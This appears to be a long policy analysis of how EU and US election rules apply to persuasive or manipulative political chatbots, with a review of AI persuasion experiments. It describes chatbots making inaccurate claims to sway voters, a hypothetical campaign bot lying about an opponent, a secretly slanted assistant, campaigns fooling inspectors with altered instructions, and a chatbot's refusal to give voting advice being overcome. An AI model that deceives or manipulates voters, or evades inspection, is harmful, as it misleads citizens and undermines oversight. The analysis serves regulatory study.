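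The withdrawal affected some parties more than others. German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the centre-right CDU and the centre-left SPD each spent about five times as much. Who Targets Me concludes that the loss of advertising probably helped shape the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. The spending figures do not establish that losing the advertisements reduced any party's vote, because there is no comparable election in which the advertisements continued.

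Dachwitz's *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026) found that the same campaigns seemed more varied without the advertisements. It also found that the platforms' recommendation algorithms had become more important, and that these algorithms reward populism. If so, the regulation reduced advertising, which has a named sponsor and a visible price, and gave a larger role to posts that have neither.

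Some advertisements evaded the platforms' own bans. A few hundred that mentioned the AfD, CDU or SPD appeared on Meta's services before the Saxony-Anhalt vote, though they reached few people and very few came from official campaigns. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes how social media platforms systemically failed to enforce the rules on political advertising during Hungary's April 2026 election. In November the European Commission invited stakeholders to discuss making the law clearer and compliance easier, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

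The withdrawal is probably the most useful part of this experience for a ban on AI manipulation, because it is a precedent for AI developers refusing all political questions.

### Cloned voices on the telephone

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the clone.

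On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, such as emergencies, the Act forbids calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. Political callers may make up to three such calls to a landline in 30 days without consent. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the breach was wilful, so 10,000 unlawful calls could cost the caller between $5 million and $15 million.

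An inspector applying this rule has to establish that the voice was synthetic and that the recipient had not consented, but does not have to decide whether the message was true or kept anyone from voting. The rule therefore also prohibits accurate calls from an AI that honestly identifies itself, if the recipient has not consented.

The FCC, however, punished the New Hampshire calls under a separate and simpler law against falsifying caller ID. It fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million over its failure to verify that number properly. Neither penalty relied on the ruling on AI voices, though a private suit by the League of Women Voters relied partly on the 1991 Act. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge of voter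 suppression and impersonating a candidate, the charges closest to the actual harm.

A campaign can avoid the rule on artificial voices by sending texts. The Act separately restricts automatic dialling, and that restriction can apply to texts, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited it to equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. Generally, neither rule covers a chatbot that texts people from a voter list, as in Wisconsin. Trial judges may also reject the FCC's ruling on artificial voices, since the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that they need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act in private suits.

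### Applying the counts to a chatbot

The 50,000 figure makes sense for television because everyone receives the same advertisement. A chatbot may hold 50,000 conversations and write something different in each, so a defendant could argue that every message reached only one person. The drafter would have to base the threshold on the number of people who talk to a system running under the same instructions. Counting everyone able to talk to the system would be useless for a general-purpose assistant, since almost anyone with an internet connection can.

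Time limits also suit chatbots less well than fake videos. Paget's *(Synthetic) Stump Speech* describes a hypothetical fake video of a candidate insulting her own supporters, released on the eve of the vote, too late to debunk. A short window suits that danger, which is greatest in the last few days. Texas, for instance, criminalises deepfake videos distributed in the 30 days before an election, according to Stewart and Littau's *The Right to Lie with AI*. An assistant with a hidden slant could influence the same voter every week for a year, mostly before any of these windows opened.

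The table shows how each measure applies to chatbots. The letters refer to the test cases in the previous section. The entries for the EU regulation are the least certain, because its definition is broad and its application to conversations is largely untested.

| Measure | Would catch | Would not catch |
|---|---|---|
| US electioneering rule | If Congress removed the exemption for phones and the internet: a campaign chatbot that discusses a federal candidate with enough voters inside the window, honest (A) or not (B). Counting potential recipients would also bring in every popular assistant, slanted or neutral | As written, any chatbot that works by text or online. Even if extended, conversations before the window or about issues alone |
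| French law of 2018 | Bots that deliberately spread an AI-written falsehood to a mass public in the last three months | Fake citizens whose posts are true (C), honest mistakes, a slant without false statements (E), and probably private chats, since the law covers communication to the public |
| Regulation (EU) 2024/900 | A campaign's chatbot without a sponsor label, fake citizens run for a hidden sponsor (C), and possibly a secretly partisan assistant (E), if someone can prove that its developer designed it to influence votes | A volunteer posting her own views (F), or a properly labelled chatbot that lies (B), unless it also breaks the targeting rules |
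| US ruling on AI voices | An AI voice agent that calls mobile phones without consent, even if it is accurate and says what it is (A) | Texts, online chats, calls that the voter makes herself, and deceptive calls to people who consented |

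## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI contains no audience size, spending limit or time window. It is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids anyone to market or use an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
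- The objective of those techniques, or their effect, is to distort a person's or group's behaviour materially.
- They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to the person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and from the distortion to the harm, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, they are what national inspectors have to work from.

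The ban binds both developers, which the Act calls providers, and deployers. The Commission expects developers to build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and it expects campaigns not to bypass them. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from a deployer's duties unless they act on behalf of an organisation. The volunteer with 200 messages (case F) could therefore lose that exemption if she was working for the campaign.

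### The evidence for each element

Subliminal techniques use stimuli that people do not consciously notice, such as an image that flashes past too quickly. An inspector could find these by examining the video or audio file. The Commission also lists "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest, but a broad reading of that definition would cover most campaign leaflets.

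Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or personal vulnerabilities. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to an individual. A technique can count as manipulative even if the target is fully aware of it, as long as she cannot control or resist its effect. The category could therefore include the nightly texts to the widower, which fall outside the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people.

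The Commission interprets the word "purposefully" so that the ban can apply even if nobody planned the manipulation. A model may learn manipulative habits from its training data, or because the people who rated its answers during training rewarded them. Inspectors can therefore use transcripts and tests of the system as evidence, without a confession or internal emails showing intent.

The ban has two exceptions. The first covers incidental manipulation if the developer took suitable precautions. The second may cover a chatbot that makes things up by accident if its developer warned users and added safeguards, but the Commission does not extend it to systems intended for or deployed in sensitive contexts, such as elections. A campaign could therefore hardly defend its chatbot by calling a false claim a hallucination. It is less clear whether the second exception covers a general-purpose assistant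 that happens to be asked about a ballot.

Either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough to meet this part of the test. A campaign's instructions to the model could show the objective. To establish the effect, an authority needs sufficient indication that the system is capable of distorting behaviour, based on scientific knowledge and any available information about its real-life impact. The authority does not have to wait until the effect has fully materialised.

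The European Commission borrows from consumer law to judge whether a distortion is material. The inspector asks whether the technique is likely to appreciably impair the decision of an average member of the targeted group. Under consumer law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and no proof is needed that a particular percentage of people were deceived. If messages are highly personalised, the inspector may consider specific individuals instead, which suits chatbots better.

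A court may reject this reading. The article refers to "causing" people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and a defendant could argue that a capacity to mislead does not by itself cause anyone to decide differently. The Commission answers that the article is meant to prevent harm before it happens.

Significant harm means a serious adverse effect on physical or psychological health, or on financial or economic interests. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, any cumulative effects, and the vulnerability of the people affected. To assess causation, the authority considers whether the developer or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. Test results and records of safeguards are therefore evidence for the defence, and their absence strengthens the authority's case. This resembles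 Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness, though the Commission is concerned with carelessness about harm.

### Lawful persuasion and personalised advertising

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The Commission says such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Consent can also matter. For example, a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if its users know about them and freely agree.

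Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. Compliance with data protection law counts in the advertiser's favour, and the Commission says that, for political advertisements, so does compliance with the consent and profiling rules in Regulation (EU) 2024/900. A campaign can document this compliance, but a voter's consent to the use of her data does not make the resulting message true.

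Part of the Commission's distinction between persuasion and manipulation fits politics badly. The Commission writes that persuasion aims at "aligning interests and benefits for both parties", whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. But a campaign wants people's votes whether or not they benefit, and its opponents will argue that they don't.

### The hospital story, element by element

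Suppose the chatbot in case B talks to 10,000 undecided voters before a parliamentary election in an EU country. It identifies itself as the candidate's AI and falsely tells them that the opponent voted to close a hospital.

The technique is deceptive because the parliamentary record proves the claim is false. Labelling the chatbot as AI makes people less likely to mistake it for a person, but does not correct the false claim about the hospital. The campaign's instructions show that it wanted to change votes. If they do not mention the hospital, the inspector can rely on the technique's effect on voters.

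Material distortion is harder to prove, though still feasible. The defence will say that a circumspect voter distrusts what campaigns tell her about their opponents. The inspector could answer with an experiment. She should compare the chatbot with an otherwise identical one that leaves out the false claim about the hospital, because a comparison with no chatbot would include the effect of its lawful arguments. If the version with the false claim wins 3 percentage points more support, the lie adds about 300 votes among the 10,000.

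Significant harm is hard to establish in this case because it is unclear who suffered it. The voter did not lose her health or money. She did lose the chance to decide based on true information, but if that loss counted as significant harm, the harm condition would add nothing to the requirement that her decision be impaired.

The opponent is "another person", and she would lose her salary if she lost her seat. But 300 votes change the margin by between 300 and 600, depending on whether they came from people who would have stayed at home or from her own supporters. If she lost by 5,000, the lie did not cause her defeat. Before polling day, the inspector would have to show that a result close enough for those votes to decide was reasonably likely.

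The remaining possible victim is the electorate, as a "group of persons". The Commission accepts that broader societal harms can compound individual ones, and the Act protects democracy, among other values. An authority determined to act could also cite the scale of the manipulation and the difficulty of rerunning an election. But the Commission says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant, and a slight wrong to each of 10,000 voters seems to fall short. Its examples of significant harm include suicide, addiction and fraud, but not a changed vote.

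The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. It argues that profiling people for political targeting could have a "significant effect" on them under data protection law without causing the "significant harm" that the AI Act requires.

The ban applies more easily to political fundraising than to political persuasion. A chatbot that frightened a pensioner into donating her savings, or sold her fake campaign bonds, would cause an ordinary financial loss. If it told her the same lies only to win her vote, the inspector would again have to argue that they harmed her.

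### The high-risk category for election systems

The AI Act has a separate "high-risk" category for systems that are allowed but need safeguards, such as risk management and human oversight. Point 8(b) of Annex III puts systems in this category if their intended purpose is to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. It leaves out systems whose output voters do not directly encounter, such as tools for campaign logistics.

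The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this broadly in some respects. Persuading people not to vote counts, as does persuading them to switch their vote. The guidelines apply whether or not the system works, and whether a party or an outside group uses it, so a European equivalent of the Wisconsin operation would be covered. The draft sorts typical systems as follows.

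| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot built to win support for a candidate or policy | Yes | Its purpose is to change voters' choices |
| AI application that matches voters with parties | Yes | Its recommendations can steer them |
| Tool that optimises who sees political advertisements | Yes | It aims to influence potential voters |
| General-purpose chatbot that refuses voting advice or gives only neutral facts | No | Its developer does not intend it to influence votes |
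| General recommendation algorithm that also shows political posts | No | Any influence is incidental |
| Generator of slogans that party staff review and send | No | It only helps to prepare material |
| Tool that schedules rallies or chooses topics | No | Voters do not see its output |
| Tool that checks the tone of finished campaign texts | Usually exempt | It only improves work a human has done |

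As the slogan generator shows, a system may count as a drafting aid, and so fall outside the category, if a member of staff approves each AI-written message before it goes out. The draft does not specify how careful this review must be.

The secretly partisan assistant in case E presents a larger problem. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the developer specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and a developer that hides a political slant will not mention it in them. Article 5 handles this better because the Commission does not require a manipulative objective to appear in the documents, but the inspector must then prove harm.

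Under the Commission's draft, general-purpose chatbots fall outside the high-risk category only if they have "sufficient safeguards". Claude refused to tell Mia Taylor in Los Angeles how to vote, then recommended a mayoral candidate after a few more prompts. It is unclear from the draft whether a refusal so easily overcome is sufficient. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* welcomes the possibility that chatbots without safeguards count as high-risk, but criticises the Commission for making this hard to find in the text and asks it to specify which safeguards would be sufficient. The draft also gives developers a reason to have their chatbots refuse voting questions altogether, since that is the clearest way to stay out of the category.

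None of these obligations applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation's stated reason is that late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight made compliance harder than expected. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 European businesses had joined in lobbying for a two-year pause. The new date for the election category is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, so France will choose its next president before the rules begin. The Commission's final guidelines are due by the end of 2026. The delay does not affect Article 5(1)(a).

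### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 7% of that turnover. For a party or campaign group that is not a business, the maximum would be €35 million, two and a half times what German political actors spent in total on online advertising in the three months before the 2025 federal election.

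National market surveillance authorities, which also handle product safety, enforce the ban. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. If a case crosses borders, the national authority must inform the Commission and the authorities in other member states, and the Commission can decide whether the system is unlawful. Separately, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

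Enforcement of the ban offers drafters little guidance so far. The ban took effect in February 2025, but member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it, and the Omnibus acknowledges delays in national oversight. The European Partnership for Democracy's review of how the Act protects elections cites no decision under Article 5(1)(a).

### Too narrow, or narrow for a reason

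Critics can cite the European Commission itself to argue that the ban barely covers politics. Its 2025 guidelines call for a narrow interpretation because breaches of Article 5 interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Its 2026 draft calls election manipulation illegitimate but leaves it mainly to other laws, including those on political advertising and online platforms. The advertising law does not forbid lies, so a properly labelled chatbot that invents a vote on a hospital could comply with it and still escape Article 5 because harm could not be proved. The European Partnership for Democracy also thinks the AI Act as a whole protects elections too weakly, mainly because the high-risk category depends on intention.

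The case for a narrow ban starts from the Commission's statement that political influencing is a legitimate activity. If a changed vote counted as significant harm, every effective campaign would cause it. Campaigns would then be protected only by the definition of a banned technique, which includes "misleading" information and the exploitation of biases. Consumer law, on which the Commission relies, treats even accurate information as misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A product-safety office could therefore threaten a political party with a €35 million fine over a selective but accurate quotation. It would also have to decide which candidates were harmful to vote for.

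This second argument is right that dropping the harm condition and changing nothing else would be dangerous, but it does not show that the condition is a good safeguard. Nobody knows whether a changed vote counts as harm, so cautious campaigns may avoid lawful messages, and reckless ones may assume that no authority will ever prove harm.

The Omnibus offers a better model in its new bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). They describe the forbidden output, so an inspector doesn't have to prove that it distorted anyone's decision. A developer is liable if it intended the system to produce such material, or if the output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and reasonable safeguards are missing.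 A deployer is liable only if it uses a system to produce such material. The European Parliament and Council argue that the bans are justified limits on free expression, partly because they are closely tailored. For instance, the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented.

A political rule in the same form could prohibit campaigns from deploying a chatbot that reproducibly misstates an opponent's recorded votes. An inspector could test for this by questioning the chatbot repeatedly and checking its answers against the record. The hospital story would breach the rule whether or not it changed anyone's vote, but an honest mistake would not if the campaign had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The rule would still not cover Case E, because the assistant states nothing false.

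## Measuring how far an AI system moves political opinions

An inspector needs an experiment to show that a chatbot's false story about a hospital changed voters' minds. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2024, mostly online with paid volunteers. The experiments measure efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with an AI system. Because the result is a single number, a drafter might want to prohibit any political chatbot that moves opinion by more than a fixed amount.

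### Running a persuasion test

An inspector could use the method from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Adapted to a campaign chatbot, the method has seven steps.

1. Publish the plan. The inspector states the question, the sample size and the calculation in advance, so that neither she nor the campaign can later pick the analysis that suits them.
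2. Recruit a sample. Most researchers use Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. An inspector should recruit from the electorate concerned.
3. Ask for a first opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement with three statements about an issue, on a scale from 0 to 100.
4. Assign people at random. Software sends some to the campaign's chatbot and the rest to a control.
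5. Hold the conversation. The chatbot has to run on the campaign's real instructions and introduce itself as it does to voters. In the *Science* experiments people could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.
6. Ask the same question again and compare the two groups' average answers.
7. Ask once more, weeks or months later, to see how much of the effect is left.

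An experiment measures the effect of the chatbot as a whole if the control group chats about a neutral subject, and only the effect of the false hospital story if the control group uses the same chatbot without that story.

The choice of outcome question matters as much. An average rise of 4 points on a 0–100 scale could mean that everyone rated a candidate 4 points higher and no vote changed, or that 8 people in 100 moved by 50 points and the rest did not move. A yes/no question about support registers only the people who change their answer. Researchers report both results in "percentage points", so a rule that uses the phrase has to specify which measure applies.

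People who leave early can also distort the result. If the chatbot annoys some voters into quitting before the second question, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the *Science* experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at slightly different rates across groups. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that none of these people had changed their minds, and the main results held.

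Using LLMs to simulate voters would be much cheaper than testing real people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested how realistic such simulations are by asking real people for their opinion after every message and comparing the pattern with that of simulated participants. An AI judge rated how human each pattern looked. Real people scored 80 out of 100, ordinary simulated participants about 65, and a more elaborate simulator that tracked related beliefs 81. But which model appeared most persuasive depended on the simulator, so an inspector who relied on a single simulator could accuse the wrong campaign. The average change in opinion also describes few of the real participants, because they fell into two groups of similar size. One barely moved, and the other moved a lot early on and then drifted part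 of the way back.

Testing general-purpose assistants requires a different set-up, because no campaign has told them to persuade anyone. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes one in which people in the UK spoke aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. It included a model with no instruction to persuade, to better reflect everyday use of a chatbot that has opinions of its own. An inspector could test the secretly partisan assistant of case E the same way, with a neutral assistant as the control.

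### How many people a test needs

Suppose about half of voters support the candidate and the outcome is a yes/no question. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). By convention an estimate counts as evidence of an effect if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so to pass that mark 80% of the time the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in all. If d is the true effect written as a fraction, d = 2.80 × √(0.5/n), which gives

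n ≈ 3.92 / d² people per group.

| True effect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 780 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 8,720 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 78,400 |

A test needs four times as many participants to detect an effect half the size. Detecting a 1-point shift takes slightly more people than all three *Science* experiments combined, which had 76,977 participants. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives less than one point as a realistic estimate of how far political advertising shifts vote choices. An inspector is therefore unlikely to be able to measure the effect of a chatbot that is only as persuasive as an ordinary political advertisement.

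If people's answers to the first and second opinion questions have a correlation of 0.8, the inspector can adjust for the first answers and needs only 36% as many people (1 − 0.8²). Comparing a chatbot with a legal limit increases the number needed. If the limit is 3 points and the chatbot's true effect is 5, the test has to detect a 2-point difference, which takes 9,800 people per group.

Paid volunteers may also react differently from voters who get a text from a campaign. A campaign could find out by randomly assigning people to different chatbots after they reply. In Wisconsin, about 10,000 people texted back. Half could have been given the persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only explained how to vote. With two groups of 5,000, the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 points. If only a quarter of them answered a question afterwards, it would double to 5.6 points. An inspector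 cannot create this comparison after the election, so the rule would have to require it in advance.

### Training, instructions and facts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their *Science* experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political issues. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points on the 0–100 scale, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message by the same model.

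The researchers then varied one factor at a time, including post-training, which is the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. The most effective kind they tested used a reward model, a second model that had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tend to persuade. At each turn, the reward model chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies.

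| What changed | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training by OpenAI on GPT-4o, same size of model | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to two open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

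Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%. Personal data had little effect, although the EU's advertising rules restrict its use most tightly.

Telling the model to use facts made it more persuasive than telling it to tell stories, appeal to moral values, or first draw out the listener's own views. Some of these other strategies did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. For someone drafting a ban, these results suggest that dangerous persuasion may rely more on factual claims than on psychological trickery.

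Many of the factual claims were wrong, though. An AI model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims across all conversations as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the researchers told GPT-4o to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

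An inspector looking for false claims should check the claims themselves, because a high persuasion score is probably not a sign of lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations improved their accuracy by about 5 points and left their persuasiveness unchanged. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, told Scientific American for its article *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

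### Candidates in three countries

In a study that *Nature* published in 2025, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's support for presidential candidates, rather than their opinions on policy. In late August and early September 2024, they recruited 2,306 Americans, asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the researchers instructed it to be respectful and stick to facts. Each conversation had three rounds of messages.

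*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles tested before their countries' 2025 elections, the shift was about 10 points for voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. It was also at least 10 points among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The effect was perhaps smaller in the US presidential race because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

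Chatbots that could not use facts were much less persuasive. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful.

404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* notes that the American chatbots also tried to make the opposing candidate's supporters less likely to vote. A test that measures only which candidate people prefer would miss this effect.

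### Comparison with advertisements and human experts

A score of 10 points is hard to interpret alone, because paid volunteers who have just read an argument are easy to persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) therefore put people and AI models in the same experiment. They studied 19,145 Americans and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and counted anyone who expressed support for a policy as a yes.

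One of the two issues was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a human advocate in a 30–60 second video. The other issue was whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15. Chatbots that argued against the increase moved opinion 13.6 points toward their side. A technical fault hid the human video on this issue, so the researchers estimated a human advocate's effect at 5.9 points by taking a figure from their 2025 study of what AI persuasion costs and adjusting it for differences between the samples.

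If real advertising usually moves votes by less than one point, the human video, like the chatbots, far outperformed it. That suggests the survey setting inflates both figures, and that the comparison between them is more useful to a regulator than either figure alone. The comparison still gives the chatbots an advantage, because a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model, while the video lasted only a minute.

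Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least, but instructions could change the ranking. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction on facts and evidence from the *Science* experiments. In their second study, it raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points and that of Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7, but lowered that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. The finding that facts persuade best therefore doesn't hold for every model, and nobody has yet explained the difference convincingly.

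Later in 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 5.9 points. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

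This is the only result in the literature that points to a limit an inspector could check from a campaign's logs, a cap on the length and speed of messages. But a chatbot under that cap would still argue as well as a champion debater while talking to thousands of voters at once, and it would give each voter less information.

The same experiments have the longest follow-up. Five to ten months later the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

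### Suspicion, and the step from opinion to action

A chatbot is less persuasive to people who have been told it is biased against their party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT argued against an economic misconception each participant held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a picture of Sam Altman, the chief executive of its maker, with a politician from the other party. This cut persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of participants who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34% to 22%. Those who had seen the warning also wrote more and argued back more.

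Other labels seem to matter less. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that a model's perceived national origin made no difference, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to weaken them. If these results hold up, telling voters that they are talking to a machine, as North Dakota and California require, will do little to protect them, but disclosing the system's political slant may do more. Voters would not discount a hidden slant like the one in case E.

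Opinions are also only a stand-in for what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked with the chatbot were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. The settings that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures, but they compared only 15 combinations of settings in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate one. Their plausible explanation is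 that opinions moved mostly among people who disagreed, while signatures came mostly from people who already agreed.

### A persuasiveness score as a legal limit

The best argument for a limit relies on the comparison with advertisements. Chen and colleagues argue that the risk from LLMs depends on whether they can match or exceed what campaigns already do. A drafter could turn this into a rule that no political chatbot may be more than twice as persuasive as a standard campaign advertisement in the same test. Society already tolerates advertisements, so nobody has to decide in the abstract how much persuasion is too much. Testing both in the same survey also cancels out much of the inflation in the measured effects.

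But the ratio is unstable. In Chen and colleagues' data, the chatbots were 1.5 times as persuasive as the human on immigration and 2.3 times on the minimum wage, so the same models would be lawful on one issue and banned on the other. The result also depends on the choice of advertisement, since an unpersuasive one raises every chatbot's ratio. And a campaign could not look up its chatbot's ratio in advance, whereas advertisers can look up whether they will reach the 50,000-person threshold.

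A more basic objection is that fair arguments persuade too, so the chatbot of case A could breach any limit, and its owner could comply by removing facts. Ethan Porter of George Washington University told Scientific American that the 2025 studies show facts and evidence "can form the bedrock of successful persuasion", which is what most people would want from a campaign. The philosopher Adina Roskies agreed that this was encouraging, but added that apparent facts sway people whether or not they are true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and that participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A persuasion score cannot separate accurate claims from inaccurate ones either.

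A limit would also affect the parties unevenly. A limit of 3 points would have banned Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot and allowed the pro-Trump one. In Chen and colleagues' second study, a limit of 20 points would have banned three of the four models when they argued for the liberal position and none when they argued for the conservative one. Part of that gap may come from the participants, because each chatbot argued with people who disagreed with it, so the two sides had different audiences. That explanation would be of little help to a court asked to ban one party's chatbot shortly before an election.

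A campaign could also cheat on the test by giving the inspector different instructions from the ones it used on voters. One change of instructions nearly halved GPT-5's effect, so this could easily let a campaign pass. The inspector would need to get the instructions used on voters from the campaign's logs.

Testing the developer's model once, before release, would not solve this, because a model's persuasiveness can change between versions. OpenAI sold two versions of GPT-4o, seven months apart, with effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points. Regulating only the largest models would not help either. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to make Llama-3.1-8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Anyone who can collect enough conversations could do the same without the original model's developer ever knowing.

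Showing that a chatbot with a true effect of 5 points exceeds a 3-point limit takes about 19,600 participants if they aren't asked their opinion before the conversation. At 20 minutes each and £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid, their fees come to about £78,000. A national regulator could afford that for a few chatbots, but no one could recruit 19,600 participants in a council district. The rule would also have to specify when to measure the effect, since an effect of 12.9 points on the day of the conversation may fall to 1.9 by the next election.

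These problems are serious enough that regulators should not use a persuasiveness score to decide whether a campaign may speak, but they could use it to decide whom to inspect. If a campaign had to keep its chatbot's transcripts and instructions for the regulator whenever the chatbot clearly outperformed an advertisement in a standard test, a false positive would leave an honest campaign with only some extra storage and paperwork.

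## Measuring manipulative techniques in what the system says

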